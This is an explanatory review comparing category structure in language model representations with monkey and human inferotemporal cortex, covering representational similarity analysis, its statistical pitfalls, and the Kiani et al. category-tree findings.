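# Nested object categories in language models and in the primate ventral visual stream

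## What is being compared: visual cortex, language models and category trees

People sort things into categories that sit inside wider categories: a beagle is a dog, a dog is a mammal and a mammal is an animal. Neurons in the visual system of monkeys respond to pictures in a pattern that partly follows such groupings, separating animals and people from all other objects. Brain scans of humans show a similar pattern. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also arrange words in categories and subcategories, even when trained only on text. This resemblance has prompted experiments that compare the two systems directly. Understanding these experiments requires some anatomy, a rough idea of how a language model works inside, and some care with the word "hierarchy", which has several meanings in this literature.

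### The ventral visual stream

Primates recognise objects largely through the ventral stream, a chain of brain areas described in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012). Signals travel from the retina through a relay in the thalamus to primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the brain, then through areas V2 and V4 to inferotemporal cortex (IT) in the temporal lobe. Each area first responds about 10 milliseconds after the one before it, so activity specific to the image has spread through much of IT about 100 milliseconds after light reaches the eye.

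Neurons respond to different features along the ventral stream. Neurons in V1 respond to edges at a particular angle in a small patch of the visual field, and some in V4 respond to the curvature of an object's outline. Neurons in IT can combine information over a wider area and respond to more complex shapes, as *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* (2026) describes.

Few IT neurons respond to only one kind of object, such as dogs or chairs. DiCarlo and his co-authors show a typical neuron, tested with 213 pictures of objects. It responded most strongly to a chair, but it responded strongly to about a tenth of the pictures, and these had no obvious feature in common. The information about the object is in the pattern of responses across many such neurons. A simple weighted sum of the responses of a few hundred randomly chosen IT neurons is enough to tell which object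 or category a monkey is looking at, even when the object moves or changes size.

Humans have a similar region, usually called occipitotemporal cortex (OTC). How exactly it corresponds to monkey IT is less certain than the frequent comparisons suggest. In 2012 DiCarlo and colleagues called the match "not well-established" and proposed that the likely counterpart is the lateral occipital cortex, a part of OTC, together with the cortex around it.

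### What an electrode and a scanner measure

Much of the monkey evidence comes from microelectrodes that experimenters lower into the cortex. The tip of a microelectrode picks up the electrical field around it. Logothetis (2012) explains in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* that researchers can filter this field to isolate the spikes of single neurons right beside the tip. A spike is the brief pulse by which a neuron sends its output. Counting a neuron's spikes over a short window after a picture appears gives one number for that neuron and picture. Repeating the count for many neurons gives each picture a long list of numbers.

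Experimenters can rarely do this in humans, so most human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. A voxel of typical size in V1 reflects some 300,000 to 500,000 neurons, according to *A modeling framework for determining modulation of neural-level tuning* (2022). The signal is also slow. *What the success of brain imaging implies about the neural code* (2017) reports that it lags neural activity by two seconds and peaks at five to six seconds. It also does not count spikes. Logothetis describes experiments in monkeys that combined electrodes with fMRI, in which the blood signal reflected a region's input and local processing more than its output. In some cases the signal stayed strong even though the neurons had stopped spiking.

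*Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI* (Dubois, de Berker and Tsao, 2015) directly compared fMRI with recordings from single neurons in the patches of macaque cortex that respond to faces. The fMRI patterns showed which way a face was pointing, as the neurons' responses did. They did not show whose face it was, although neurons in the anterior patches carried that information very strongly. The researchers concluded that fMRI misses information when the responses that carry it are only weakly clustered. A human fMRI study that finds broad categories but no finer ones may therefore reflect the limits of fMRI as much as the organisation of the cortex.

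### Inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones, and replaces each token with an identification number. These numbers are arbitrary, so the number for "dog" need not be closer to the number for "cat" than to the number for "chair".

For each token, the model then retrieves a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called the token's embedding. A stack of layers modifies these vectors, and each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens. The vector for "bat" therefore ends up different in a text about caves than in one about baseball. The vectors inside the stack are called activations.

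At the end of the stack the model has to turn its last activation into a prediction. For this it has one more vector for every token in its vocabulary, the unembedding vector. Write *h* for the final activation and *u*(*w*) for the unembedding vector of token *w*. The score of *w* is the dot product *h* · *u*(*w*): multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. The probability that *w* comes next is then

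P(*w* | text so far) = exp(*h* · *u*(*w*)) / Σ exp(*h* · *u*(*v*)),

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. After the words "A robin is a kind of", a good model gives "bird" a high score. Training adjusts the embeddings, the layers and the unembedding vectors so that the tokens that really came next, in a very large body of text, receive higher probabilities. No step of this training labels a word as an animal or a tool, though the text itself contains plenty of sentences that do.

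Researchers also use "embedding" more loosely, for any vector that represents a word, a sentence or an image. So anyone claiming that a model groups animals together needs to specify where in the model the vectors come from. Unlike its activations, a token's unembedding vector is the same in every context. A name such as "polar bear" may take up several tokens, so the researcher has to choose which vector, or which average of vectors, represents it.

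Despite these differences, both systems produce a list of numbers for each item. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, treat such a list as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. A layer of a language model can be described the same way, with one dimension for each number in the vector. Items that produce similar responses are close together in these spaces. Researchers can therefore compare a brain with a model using the distances between items, without matching neurons to coordinates.

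### Three meanings of "hierarchy"

Vision scientists often use "hierarchy" for the sequence of processing stages from V1 to IT. The layers of a language model form a hierarchy in this sense too. But a system can have many stages without sorting its inputs into categories and subcategories.

The responses at a single stage have nested category structure if the points for different dogs lie close together, inside a looser group of mammals, which lies inside a still looser group of animals. A researcher can therefore look for this structure in IT alone, or in a single layer of a model.

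A reference taxonomy is a tree of categories that people have drawn up. The usual choice is WordNet, an English database that George Miller created at Princeton University. Its editors grouped words into sets of synonyms, about 120,000 in the 2025 edition, and linked narrower sets to wider ones by the relation "is a kind of". For example, "pigeon" is linked to "bird", which is linked through further steps to "animal". Researchers check whether the distances in a model or a brain follow this tree.

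The choice of category tree affects the result. Leys, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Representational dynamics of the main dimensions of object space*, used an animal taxonomy with six levels, running from two groups of mammals through birds, reptiles and amphibians, and fish down to invertebrates with exoskeletons. They describe this ordering as intuitive and human-centred, not strictly biological. A tree of animal kinds also can't represent one of the main divisions that Kriegeskorte and Kievit report in high-level visual cortex, between faces and bodies, because these are parts of an animal.

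### How much a category claim asserts

When a study reports that a brain area or a model "represents" animals as a category, the evidence is often that a linear classifier can separate animals from other items. The classifier multiplies each number in the response to an item by a weight, adds up the results and labels the item an animal if the sum passes a threshold. Geometrically, it places a flat boundary between animals and everything else. Success on items not used to set the weights shows that a simple readout can recover the category.

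Those held-out items are essential because a flat boundary in *d* dimensions can divide *d* + 1 points into any two groups, unless the points are specially aligned. With 200 words, each represented by a vector of 4,000 numbers, a researcher could find a boundary that perfectly separates two randomly assigned groups.

Even when a readout is sound, the members of a category may not form a group. Kriegeskorte and Kievit illustrate this with a hypothetical case in which all items form one cloud, with one category on the left and the other on the right. A classifier separates the categories easily, yet an item near the middle has close neighbours from the other category. The two also review a human fMRI study in which researchers could decode colours most accurately from V1, but the distances between colours in V4, not V1, matched the way people perceive them.

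Calling a category a cluster makes the further claim that its members are closer to one another than to other items. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) measures this for each category of nouns by taking the mean cosine between members' vectors and subtracting their mean cosine with all other nouns. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The nouns came from a standard inventory of children's vocabulary, and the vectors from a model that learns from images together with words. With the best-performing image encoder, nine of ten categories scored higher than they did when the category labels were randomly shuffled. This is good evidence for clusters, but it doesn't show whether any of the ten categories group into broader ones.

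Nesting is a stronger claim than clustering because it also concerns the distances between clusters. A dog and a horse should be closer to each other than either is to a hammer. In a perfect tree, the two longest distances among any three items are equal. This property is called ultrametric, and real measurements only approximate it. Data can form tight clusters without coming close to this property. If large animals, small animals, large objects and small objects form four tight clusters at the corners of a square, the distances don't show whether animacy or size is the wider division. Hierarchical clustering, the usual procedure for drawing trees from data, will still draw a tree, so a tree diagram alone is weak evidence that the categories nest.

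### Patients who lost living things or artefacts

The broadest division researchers report in visual cortex is animacy, which separates animals and people from all other objects. Neurologists saw a similar division in patients before brain imaging showed it. In *Category Specific Semantic Impairments*, Warrington and Shallice (1984) studied four people recovering from herpes simplex encephalitis, an infection that had damaged mainly their temporal lobes. They showed two of the patients 48 pictures of animals and plants and 48 of inanimate objects. J.B.R. identified 6% of the living things and 90% of the objects, while S.B.Y. identified none of the living things and 75% of the objects.

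Spoken names gave much the same result, so the problem was not confined to vision. J.B.R. defined a briefcase as a "small case used by students to carry papers" but could only say "don't know" for a parrot. J.B.R. often knew the general category of a thing without being able to identify it. On hearing the names of living things, J.B.R. could identify 8% of them but could give the general category for 90%. With another list of words, J.B.R. could give the general category for between 50% and 63%.

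Brain damage can impair the naming of animals more than that of most other things, or less, so difficulty alone cannot explain both patterns. Hillis and Caramazza (1991), in *Category-Specific Naming and Comprehension Impairment*, tested two patients on the same 144 pictures. J.J., after a stroke, named 91% of the animals and 20% of everything else. P.S., after a head injury, named 39% of the animals, 25% of the vegetables and 90% of the rest.

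What patients lose, though, only partly follows the division between animate and inanimate things. Warrington and Shallice asked J.B.R. to define twelve words from each of 26 categories. J.B.R. defined ten body parts and ten vehicles but only two musical instruments and two kinds of cloth. A healthy control defined all twelve instruments. J.B.R. also did badly on foods. According to *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (2020), patients with this kind of encephalitis generally have a broad impairment of meaning that is worse for living things, rather than a loss confined to them.

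*Neuropsychological evidence for the temporal dynamics of category-specific naming* (2017) describes two explanations that have competed since. Warrington and Shallice proposed that people tell living things and foods apart by fine differences in colour, shape and texture, and tell artefacts apart by what they are for. Damage to stored sensory knowledge would then impair knowledge of living things most, even if the brain had no separate category for them. Caramazza and Shelton argued instead that evolution has produced separate mechanisms for separate domains of objects. The location of the damage does not show which explanation is right, and some of the damage lies outside the ventral stream. *Inborn and experience-dependent models of categorical brain organization* (2015) links the loss of knowledge about artefacts to a network in the left frontal, parietal and middle temporal regions,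 where the brain stores components of actions. The patients provide evidence about knowledge in general, and only indirect evidence about visual cortex.

Comparing visual cortex with a language model raises the same question of whether a system represents real categories or simpler properties that happen to line up with them. Visual cortex processes signals that began as light, while a text-only model processes token numbers, which don't themselves encode anything about fur or legs. Researchers report that both systems separate animals from other things and divide them further. The two systems may have arrived at the same concepts by different routes, but two unrelated regularities could also produce the same split. Animals look alike, since most have faces and limbs, and the words for them appear in similar sentences, about eating, breeding and dying. Kriegeskorte and Kievit review a finding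 that counts against the visual part of this second explanation. The animate–inanimate division follows a gradient across the ventral temporal cortex, and the gradient is unaltered in people blind from birth, who have never seen a face or a limb.

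## How similarity analysis compares a brain with a model

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is one of the most common ways to measure how alike two systems are across a set of items. It compares the distances between items in one system with the distances between the same items in the other. Researchers need such a measure because visual cortex and a language model could both separate animals from other things but share no finer distinctions. The main alternatives to RSA are encoding models and centred kernel alignment, and the three methods can produce different results for the same brain and model.

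### From response vectors to a table of distances

RSA begins inside each system, with the distance between the response vectors of every two items. The usual distance is 1 − *r*, where *r* is the Pearson correlation between the two items' vectors. If *x*(*i*, *k*) is the response of channel *k* (a neuron, voxel or model coordinate) to item *i*, and *m*(*i*) is the mean response to item *i* over all channels, then

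*r*(*i*, *j*) = Σ [*x*(*i*, *k*) − *m*(*i*)] [*x*(*j*, *k*) − *m*(*j*)] / √( Σ [*x*(*i*, *k*) − *m*(*i*)]² · Σ [*x*(*j*, *k*) − *m*(*j*)]² ),

with each sum running over the channels. The distance is 0 when the two patterns rise and fall together exactly, 1 when they are unrelated and 2 when they are opposite. Subtracting the means and dividing by the spread removes the overall strength of the response. If a dog drives every neuron twice as hard as a cat does, in the same proportions, the distance between them is 0.

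Cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two patterns, doesn't subtract each pattern's mean first, as correlation distance does. The patterns (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) are at the maximum correlation distance of 2, but their cosine distance is only 0.29, because all the numbers are positive. Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two patterns, also depends on their overall strength. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, point out that in RSA the analyst chooses both the distance measure and how to compare the two sets of distances.

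Brain data bring a further problem, which is noise. Two pictures that evoke exactly the same response will still produce slightly different measurements, so noise pushes distances upward. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, use a cross-validated Mahalanobis distance to remove this bias. It needs at least two separate measurements, or runs, of every item. With *M* runs, let *δ*(*m*) be the difference between the responses to items *i* and *j* in run *m*. The distance is

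*d*(*i*, *j*) = [1 / *M*(*M* − 1)] Σ *δ*(*m*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ *δ*(*n*),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different runs *m* and *n*, and *S* is the estimated covariance of the noise. Multiplying by *S*⁻¹ gives noisy channels less weight and corrects for noise that channels share. Multiplying differences from separate runs removes the bias, because the noise in one run is independent of the noise in another. Take a single voxel that responds identically to two pictures. Its measured difference might be 0.3 in one run and −0.2 in the next. Squaring these and averaging gives 0.065, a distance where there is none. Their product is −0.06, and over many runs such products average out to zero. The estimate can therefore be negative, which a true distance never is.

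Noise can also create a pattern in the distances. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) showed in *Representational structure or task structure?* that the standard use of linear regression to estimate fMRI responses creates spurious structure in the similarities. A language model doesn't have this problem because the same text run through the same weights gives the same vector.

Researchers can also derive distances from a classifier's mistakes, treating items it often confuses as close together. Kaneshiro, Perreau Guimaraes and colleagues (2015) did this in *A Representational Similarity Analysis of the Dynamics of Object Processing*, using EEG, the electrical activity at the scalp, from ten people who viewed 72 pictures. They trained a classifier to identify the picture or its category from the EEG of a single viewing. Human faces were the most distinct category, and fruits and vegetables formed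 a single cluster with man-made objects.

Whatever the measure, the distances go into a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), a table with one row and one column for each item. The distance from *i* to *j* equals the distance from *j* to *i*, so a table for *N* items holds *N*(*N* − 1)/2 separate numbers. Six items give 15. *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008) used the same 92 pictures for humans and monkeys, which gives 4,186 numbers for each species.

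### Comparing two tables

The RSA score is the correlation between the two RDMs over all these pairs of items. Pearson correlation assumes that distances in one system grow in proportion to distances in the other. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, consider this assumption questionable for fMRI and recommend rank correlations, which use only the order of the distances. Spearman's coefficient is the common choice. When a model predicts many equal distances, for example that all animals are equally far apart, they prefer Kendall's τA, because the other coefficients tend to favour such a model over a more detailed one that is true. τA is the number of pairs of distances that the two systems rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

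A small example shows how much a high score can hide. Take three animals and three objects, and two systems with these distances:

| Pair | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| dog–horse | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| dog–parrot | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| horse–parrot | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| hammer–saw | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| hammer–cup | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| saw–cup | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| each of the nine animal–object pairs | 0.90 | 0.90 |

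The Pearson correlation over all 15 pairs is 0.97, and Spearman's is 0.94. Yet the systems differ in which animals are most alike. The dog is closest to the horse in A but to the parrot in B. The correlation is exactly zero over the three animal pairs, and also over the three object pairs. The high correlations come entirely from the animal–object split, which accounts for about 97% of the variance of the distances in A and 98% in B. Kendall's τA is lower, at 0.51, but the nine tied distances limit it so that even a perfect copy of A would score only 0.63 against A.

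Two sets of distances can correlate only because both reflect the same categories. Correlating the distances separately within each category reveals whether this is so. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues ran this kind of check on their 92 pictures, because the categories alone might have explained the match between humans and monkeys.

### Shuffled labels and noise ceilings

To test whether a score could be due to chance, researchers shuffle the item labels of one RDM, moving its rows and columns together, and compute the correlation again. They repeat this thousands of times and count how often the shuffled RDM scores at least as high as the real one. A standard significance test would be wrong because the entries of an RDM aren't independent. With six items, for example, each item appears in five of the 15 pairs.

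Six items have only 720 possible orders, so all of them can be checked. In the example, 48 orders score at least as high as the real labels, which gives a *p*-value of 0.067. The result falls short of significance only because there are so few items. With ten animals and ten objects, about one shuffle in 92,000 would keep the two groups intact, so two systems that shared only this split would easily produce a significant result. To test for finer agreement, the researcher has to shuffle labels only within each category. In the six-item example, 24 of the 36 such shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, so there is no sign of agreement within the categories.

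Schütt and colleagues regard a significant score as weak evidence even without such a split. Pictures that look nearly the same tend to evoke similar responses in almost any visual system, so correlations between RDMs are usually positive even when the representations are very different. A significant result shows that the two systems share some information about the items, but not that the tested model is a good one. The researchers advise comparing the model with rival models and with the noise ceiling.

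The noise ceiling is an estimate of how well the true model of a brain region would score, given the noise in the data and the differences between people. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* describes how to calculate a lower and an upper bound for it. The lower bound is the average correlation between each person's RDM and the average RDM of everyone else. The upper bound is calculated the same way, except that each person is included in the average they are compared with. The lower bound is slightly too low because the average of the others is itself noisy, and the upper bound is slightly too high because each person's noise is on both sides of the comparison.

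A correlation of 0.3 can therefore be poor for one data set and close to the best possible for another. But reaching the ceiling shows only that a model matches the distinctions these data capture. If the scanner misses fine distinctions, as fMRI did with the identity of faces, a model with only the coarse split may reach the ceiling too.

Any claim about "objects" or "animals" in general also has to hold for items outside the experiment. Schütt and colleagues simulated pairs of models that performed equally well over a large pool of stimuli, and drew a small sample from the pool for each experiment. Tests that allowed for differences between people, but not for the choice of stimuli, often wrongly favored one model, in up to 60% of cases with 40 simulated people. Adding people made this worse, because it made the estimates more precise only for the particular stimuli sampled. Resampling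 the stimuli as well as the people when estimating the uncertainty addresses this problem. In the simulations, their corrected version of this procedure was accurate with at least 20 people and 40 stimuli.

### Why clustering always draws a tree

An RDM is hard to read, so many studies turn it into a tree by hierarchical clustering. In average-linkage clustering, each item starts as its own group. The procedure merges the two closest groups and repeats this until one group remains. The distance between two groups is the average distance over all pairs with one item from each. The height at which two branches of the tree meet is the distance between the groups when they merged.

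In system A, dog and horse merge at 0.2. The parrot joins them at 0.35, the average of 0.3 and 0.4. The other three objects merge in the same way, and the two triples meet at 0.9. In system B, dog and parrot merge at 0.2, the horse joins them at 0.35, and the triples again meet at 0.9. The two trees have the same shape and heights, and differ only in the names on the lowest branches.

Hierarchical clustering makes *N* − 1 merges for *N* items whatever the data look like, so it produces a complete tree even when the items don't form groups. Suppose four items differ only in size and lie on a line at 0, 1, 2.1 and 3. The gaps between neighbours are nearly equal, at 1, 1.1 and 0.9. Average linkage merges the last two items at 0.9, the first two at 1, and the two pairs at 2.05, so the tree shows two distinct clusters. It also places the second and third items 2.05 apart, although the distance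 between them is 1.1.

Nili and colleagues note that clustering assumes that some categories exist, though not which ones. They contrast it with multidimensional scaling, which places the items on a flat map so that the distances between them match those in the RDM as closely as possible. A continuum still appears as a continuum on such a map. Another check is to compare the distances read off the tree with the measured ones, as in the four-item example. Large mismatches mean that the tree describes the data badly.

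### Encoding models, which reweight the features

An encoding model predicts the brain's responses themselves. For each voxel or neuron, a regression finds a set of weights *w*(1), *w*(2) and so on, and the predicted response to an item is

*w*(1) *f*(1) + *w*(2) *f*(2) + … + *w*(*p*) *f*(*p*),

where *f*(1) to *f*(*p*) are the numbers in the model's vector for that item. The researcher fits the weights on some of the items and scores the predictions on the rest.

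Because of these weights, an encoding model and RSA can disagree. Suppose one coordinate of a language model's vectors differs by 0.1 between animals and objects, while another tracks how common a word is and varies by 10. Almost all the distance between any two words then comes from word frequency. RSA will give a low score against a brain region organised by animacy, but an encoding model can predict the region well by giving the first coordinate a large weight and the second a weight near zero. Both results are correct, because the model's vectors contain the animacy distinction but the distances between them don't reflect it. A good encoding score is therefore no evidence that a model's own vectors form nested categories. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) similarly concludes, from a mathematical argument, that a close linear match between two systems does not guarantee a high RSA score,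 even when both solve a hard task.

RSA has the reverse weakness, because high-variance features dominate the distances whether or not they matter to what the system does. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), two small networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even looked less similar to each other under RSA than either did to a network that computed only simple linear features.

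Schütt and colleagues point out that when the model and the brain data both have many dimensions, many sets of weights fit about equally well. The researcher then needs a lot of data and an extra assumption, such as a preference for small weights, so the score reflects that assumption as well as the model.

Some methods combine the two approaches. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) reports both ordinary RSA and a "voxel-encoding" version, which first fits a linear readout from the model to the brain and then builds the RDM from the predicted responses. The two versions can measure different things about the same model, so a reader needs to know which one a study used.

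### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is closer to RSA, since its basic form fits no weights. It works with inner products between items instead of distances. Put the responses in a matrix *X* with one row per item and subtract the mean of each column, so that every channel averages zero over the items. The entry *K*(*i*, *j*) of the matrix *K* = *XX*ᵀ is then the inner product of the centred vectors for items *i* and *j*. With *L* as the same matrix for the second system, linear CKA is

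Σ *K*(*i*, *j*) *L*(*i*, *j*) / √( Σ *K*(*i*, *j*)² · Σ *L*(*i*, *j*)² ),

where the sums run over all pairs, including each item with itself. The result lies between 0 and 1, and it doesn't change when someone rotates either set of points or rescales it as a whole.

Khaous and Wisniewski trace this design to a failure of earlier methods, which ignored any difference that an invertible linear map could undo and made trained and untrained networks look alike. CKA is stricter, but they cite later work that changed its value almost arbitrarily without materially changing what the network computed.

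CKA has the same problem in the six-item example. If the distances are 1 − *r* and each response vector is first standardised, linear CKA is 0.99, because the shared split dominates the inner products as it does the distances.

### When different features give the same score

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) argue in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that even a fine-grained match can arise between systems that respond to entirely different features. Suppose one system responds to how shiny objects are and another responds only to their shape. If objects of similar shininess also tend to have similar shapes, the two systems' representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs) will match.

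Dujmović and colleagues first showed this with two artificial systems and a handful of categories. One system compared items by the straight-line distance between their features, the other by the angle between them. The two systems' RDMs correlated strongly for a set of birds and bicycles, but weakly for dogs and aeroplanes from the same made-up population. They call the misleading agreement a "mimic effect" and its dependence on the items a "modulation effect".

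In one of their next experiments, which used image-recognition networks, they took 3,200 images in eight categories that other researchers had shown to macaques, and added a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels to each. The position of the patch indicated the category, and they chose the positions so that the distances between patches followed the distances between categories in monkey IT. Networks trained on these images learned to rely on the patch alone, and their accuracy fell to around chance without it. On images with the patch, they still matched monkey IT as well as a normally trained network did. When the researchers placed the patches without regard to the monkey data, the match was significantly weaker.

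The pixel positions in that design came from the brain data, so it could seem set up to produce a match. A further experiment, the most relevant to nested categories, did not take the positions from brain data. It used six categories: human and animal faces, human and animal bodies, and natural and artificial objects. The researchers placed a telltale pixel for each category by hand, following the category tree. Pixels for animate things were near one another, and within that group the pixels for faces were near one another. Networks that had learned only the pixel positions matched human IT as well as a network trained on natural images. The match was significantly worse when the positions were random. Any property whose values follow the category tree could therefore produce a good score, and in real pictures colour, texture and outline may all follow it to some degree.

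The experiments prove that such false matches are possible, but not that any published match is false, as Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge. The networks had an unusually clean shortcut that no photograph of an animal provides. RSA's result was correct in one sense, since the category tree was in the pixel positions as well as in the brain data, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the networks recognized animals.

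How damaging this is depends on what a researcher means by a shared representation. Dujmović and colleagues describe two views. On one, a representation gets its content from the things in the world that it responds to, so a pixel detector and an animal detector represent different things however well their RDMs agree. On the other, which philosophers call holism, content consists in the relations among a system's own states, so two systems share a representation if those relations match. Comparisons with text-only models fit holism better, since such a model has no access to shininess or shape. But a holist still has to explain why the match can change with the choice of items.

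### What statistics can and cannot repair

The methods of Schütt and colleagues address part of this criticism. Comparing several models helps avoid mistaking a statistically significant score for a good explanation, and resampling the stimuli shows how much a result depends on particular items. Neither step removes a confound that runs through the whole stimulus set. If every picture contains a pixel that reveals its category, so does every picture in a resample, and the network that relies on that pixel still scores as well as the network that recognises objects. Cross-validation has the same limitation. A new experiment can separate the two networks by using items on which they make different predictions. When Dujmović and colleagues tested their patch networks on images without the patch, the match with the brain data was low.

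Khaous and Wisniewski used vowels to measure how much the choice of items matters. Phoneticians can locate any vowel by its two lowest resonances, which provides an independent, standard geometry for judging a speech model. Across 15 languages, the gap between trained speech models and simple sound features was 0.0545 in RSA score. Changing which vowel categories were compared, while keeping their number fixed, moved the gap by 0.146 on average. Changing the number of categories made almost no difference. These choices affected the ranking of languages but not the ranking of models. Object categories are very different from vowels, but the choice of items probably matters as much for them. A study that reports one score for one list of nouns or pictures would then leave its largest source of uncertainty unmeasured.

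Even with good items, a high similarity score can miss differences in internal organisation. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and pushed the units of some of them to specialise in single digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. The RSA score between specialised and ordinary networks was 0.961, compared with 0.958 among ordinary networks, and CKA was 0.976 in both cases. Yet the specialised networks used more class-specific pathways and did worse on blurred images. Bertram and colleagues conclude that RSA and CKA describe how well a population can be read out, but not how it is organised inside. A match between a language model and IT would therefore not show whether either has dedicated "animal" units.

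*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) finds that RSA does track function in simple linear networks when some constraint forces a single RDM for each function. RSA scores are then stable, even though many different sets of weights compute the same function. If the network can represent details that the task doesn't need, its RDM can drift while its behaviour stays constant, and the scores fluctuate unpredictably. Nobody knows how strongly such constraints apply to visual cortex or a large language model.

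Some critics go further. *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) argues that different similarity measures pair up different mechanisms in the network and the brain, and that the method provides no way to decide which pairing matters. Ramirez (2026), in *Why "Convergent Evidence" and "Representational Similarity Analysis" Fail as Methodological Principles*, objects to treating RSA as a principled way to combine evidence across species and measurement techniques. Dujmović and colleagues, who are more moderate, recommend using RSA to test explicit hypotheses, each written as its own RDM. One RDM might hold the distances that a pure animacy split predicts, and another the differences in brightness between the pictures. A researcher can then see which RDM fits the brain data best, but can only test explanations that someone has thought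 to write down.

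## The category tree in monkey and human inferotemporal cortex

Hierarchical clustering produces a tree from any set of distances, so the evidence for a category tree in IT depends on whether its branches match real categories better than chance. In the most detailed test, *Object Category Structure in Response Patterns of Neuronal Population in Monkey Inferior Temporal Cortex*, Kiani, Esteky and colleagues (2007) recorded from two macaques that were shown more than a thousand pictures. The resulting tree first separates animate from inanimate things, then divides the animate side several more times but hardly divides the inanimate side. Later studies used the same neurons, or some of the same pictures, to find out when the branches appear, whether humans share them, and how far they match people's judgments of similarity.

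### Recording 674 neurons

The two monkeys had never been trained to sort objects. They had grown up in human houses and later in zoos, so they had probably seen many kinds of objects and animals. In the experiment they only had to keep their eyes on a small spot, for which they received a drop of juice about every two seconds. Colour pictures of single objects on a grey background appeared at the centre of the screen for 105 milliseconds each, with no gap between them.

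Kiani and colleagues recorded from 322 neurons in one monkey and 352 in the other, all in the anterior part of IT. They kept every neuron they could isolate reliably, whatever it responded to. Searching for face-selective neurons, for example, would have built a face category into the data. They showed the set of pictures about ten times at each recording site and measured each neuron's average activity from 71 to 210 milliseconds after each picture appeared. They then put all the neurons on a common scale, so that very active ones wouldn't dominate, and calculated the distance 1 − *r* between every pair of 1,084 pictures.

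The correlations behind these distances ranged from −0.31 to 0.54, so even the most similar pictures produced quite different responses. Correlations were generally positive between two animate things and negative between an animate thing and an inanimate one. A two-dimensional map of the pictures could capture only about 35% of the variance. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2014) estimated that object responses in anterior IT vary along about 93 independent dimensions. Any tree with a dozen or so named branches leaves out a lot of this variation.

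### Scoring a branch against a category

Kiani and colleagues built the tree by average linkage, without using any category labels. They then listed 23 everyday categories, such as fish, cars and fruit, each with at least 12 pictures in the set. For each category they searched the tree for the best-matching node. A node is a point where two branches join, and it contains all the pictures below it. The search used two ratios:

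ratio 1 = category members under the node / all members of the category

ratio 2 = category members under the node / all pictures under the node

A node's score is the average of the two ratios, so a node that contains all the fish and nothing else scores 1. However, an uninformative node can still score about 0.5. A node with a single picture of a fish has a ratio 2 of 1 and a ratio 1 near zero, while the root node has a ratio 1 of 1 and a low ratio 2 because it contains every picture. The researchers therefore estimated a chance score for each category from random groups of pictures of the same size. They counted a match only if the score exceeded chance by four standard deviations and the node held more than half of the category.

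These are the scores for the main branches and for several categories that failed:

| Category | Ratio 1 | Ratio 2 | Score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animate | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Faces | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Bodies | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Hands | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Primate faces | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Human faces | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
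| Monkey faces | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Inanimate | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Cars | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Furniture | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Common tools | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Fruit | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

### From animals down to monkey faces

At the top of the tree, one branch contained 94% of the animate pictures and few inanimate ones. This branch included smaller groups of faces, hands and bodies. The faces divided into those of primates and those of other animals, and the primate faces into human and monkey faces. The bodies divided into one group of humans, birds and four-limbed animals and another of fish, reptiles and insects.

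Some of these groups matched their categories much more closely than others. The human-face node held 62 of the 64 human faces and almost nothing else. The best node for non-primate faces held only 38% of them, and the best node for bird bodies held only 16%, although birds and four-limbed animals together scored 0.83. Eight of the eleven animate categories had a matching node. Separate trees built from each monkey's neurons had the same main divisions, and the two monkeys' category scores correlated at about 0.8.

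This tree separates faces from bodies more widely than it separates any species, so a cat's face and a cat's body belong to different branches, unlike in WordNet's tree of animal kinds. Human bodies are grouped with the bodies of birds and four-limbed animals, apart from human faces. One node, scoring 0.83, joined faces with hands. A language model that places "cat" inside "mammal" and "mammal" inside "animal" could share monkey IT's widest division and still have quite different levels below it.

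### One inanimate category in twelve

Of the twelve inanimate categories, only cars had a matching node. The best node for furniture held four of the 25 furniture pictures, and the best for fruit held two of the 17 fruit pictures. One node held all twelve leaf pictures, but only 2% of the pictures under it were leaves. Trees, flowers, vegetables, other food, lamps, kitchen utensils, tools and home appliances had no matching node either.

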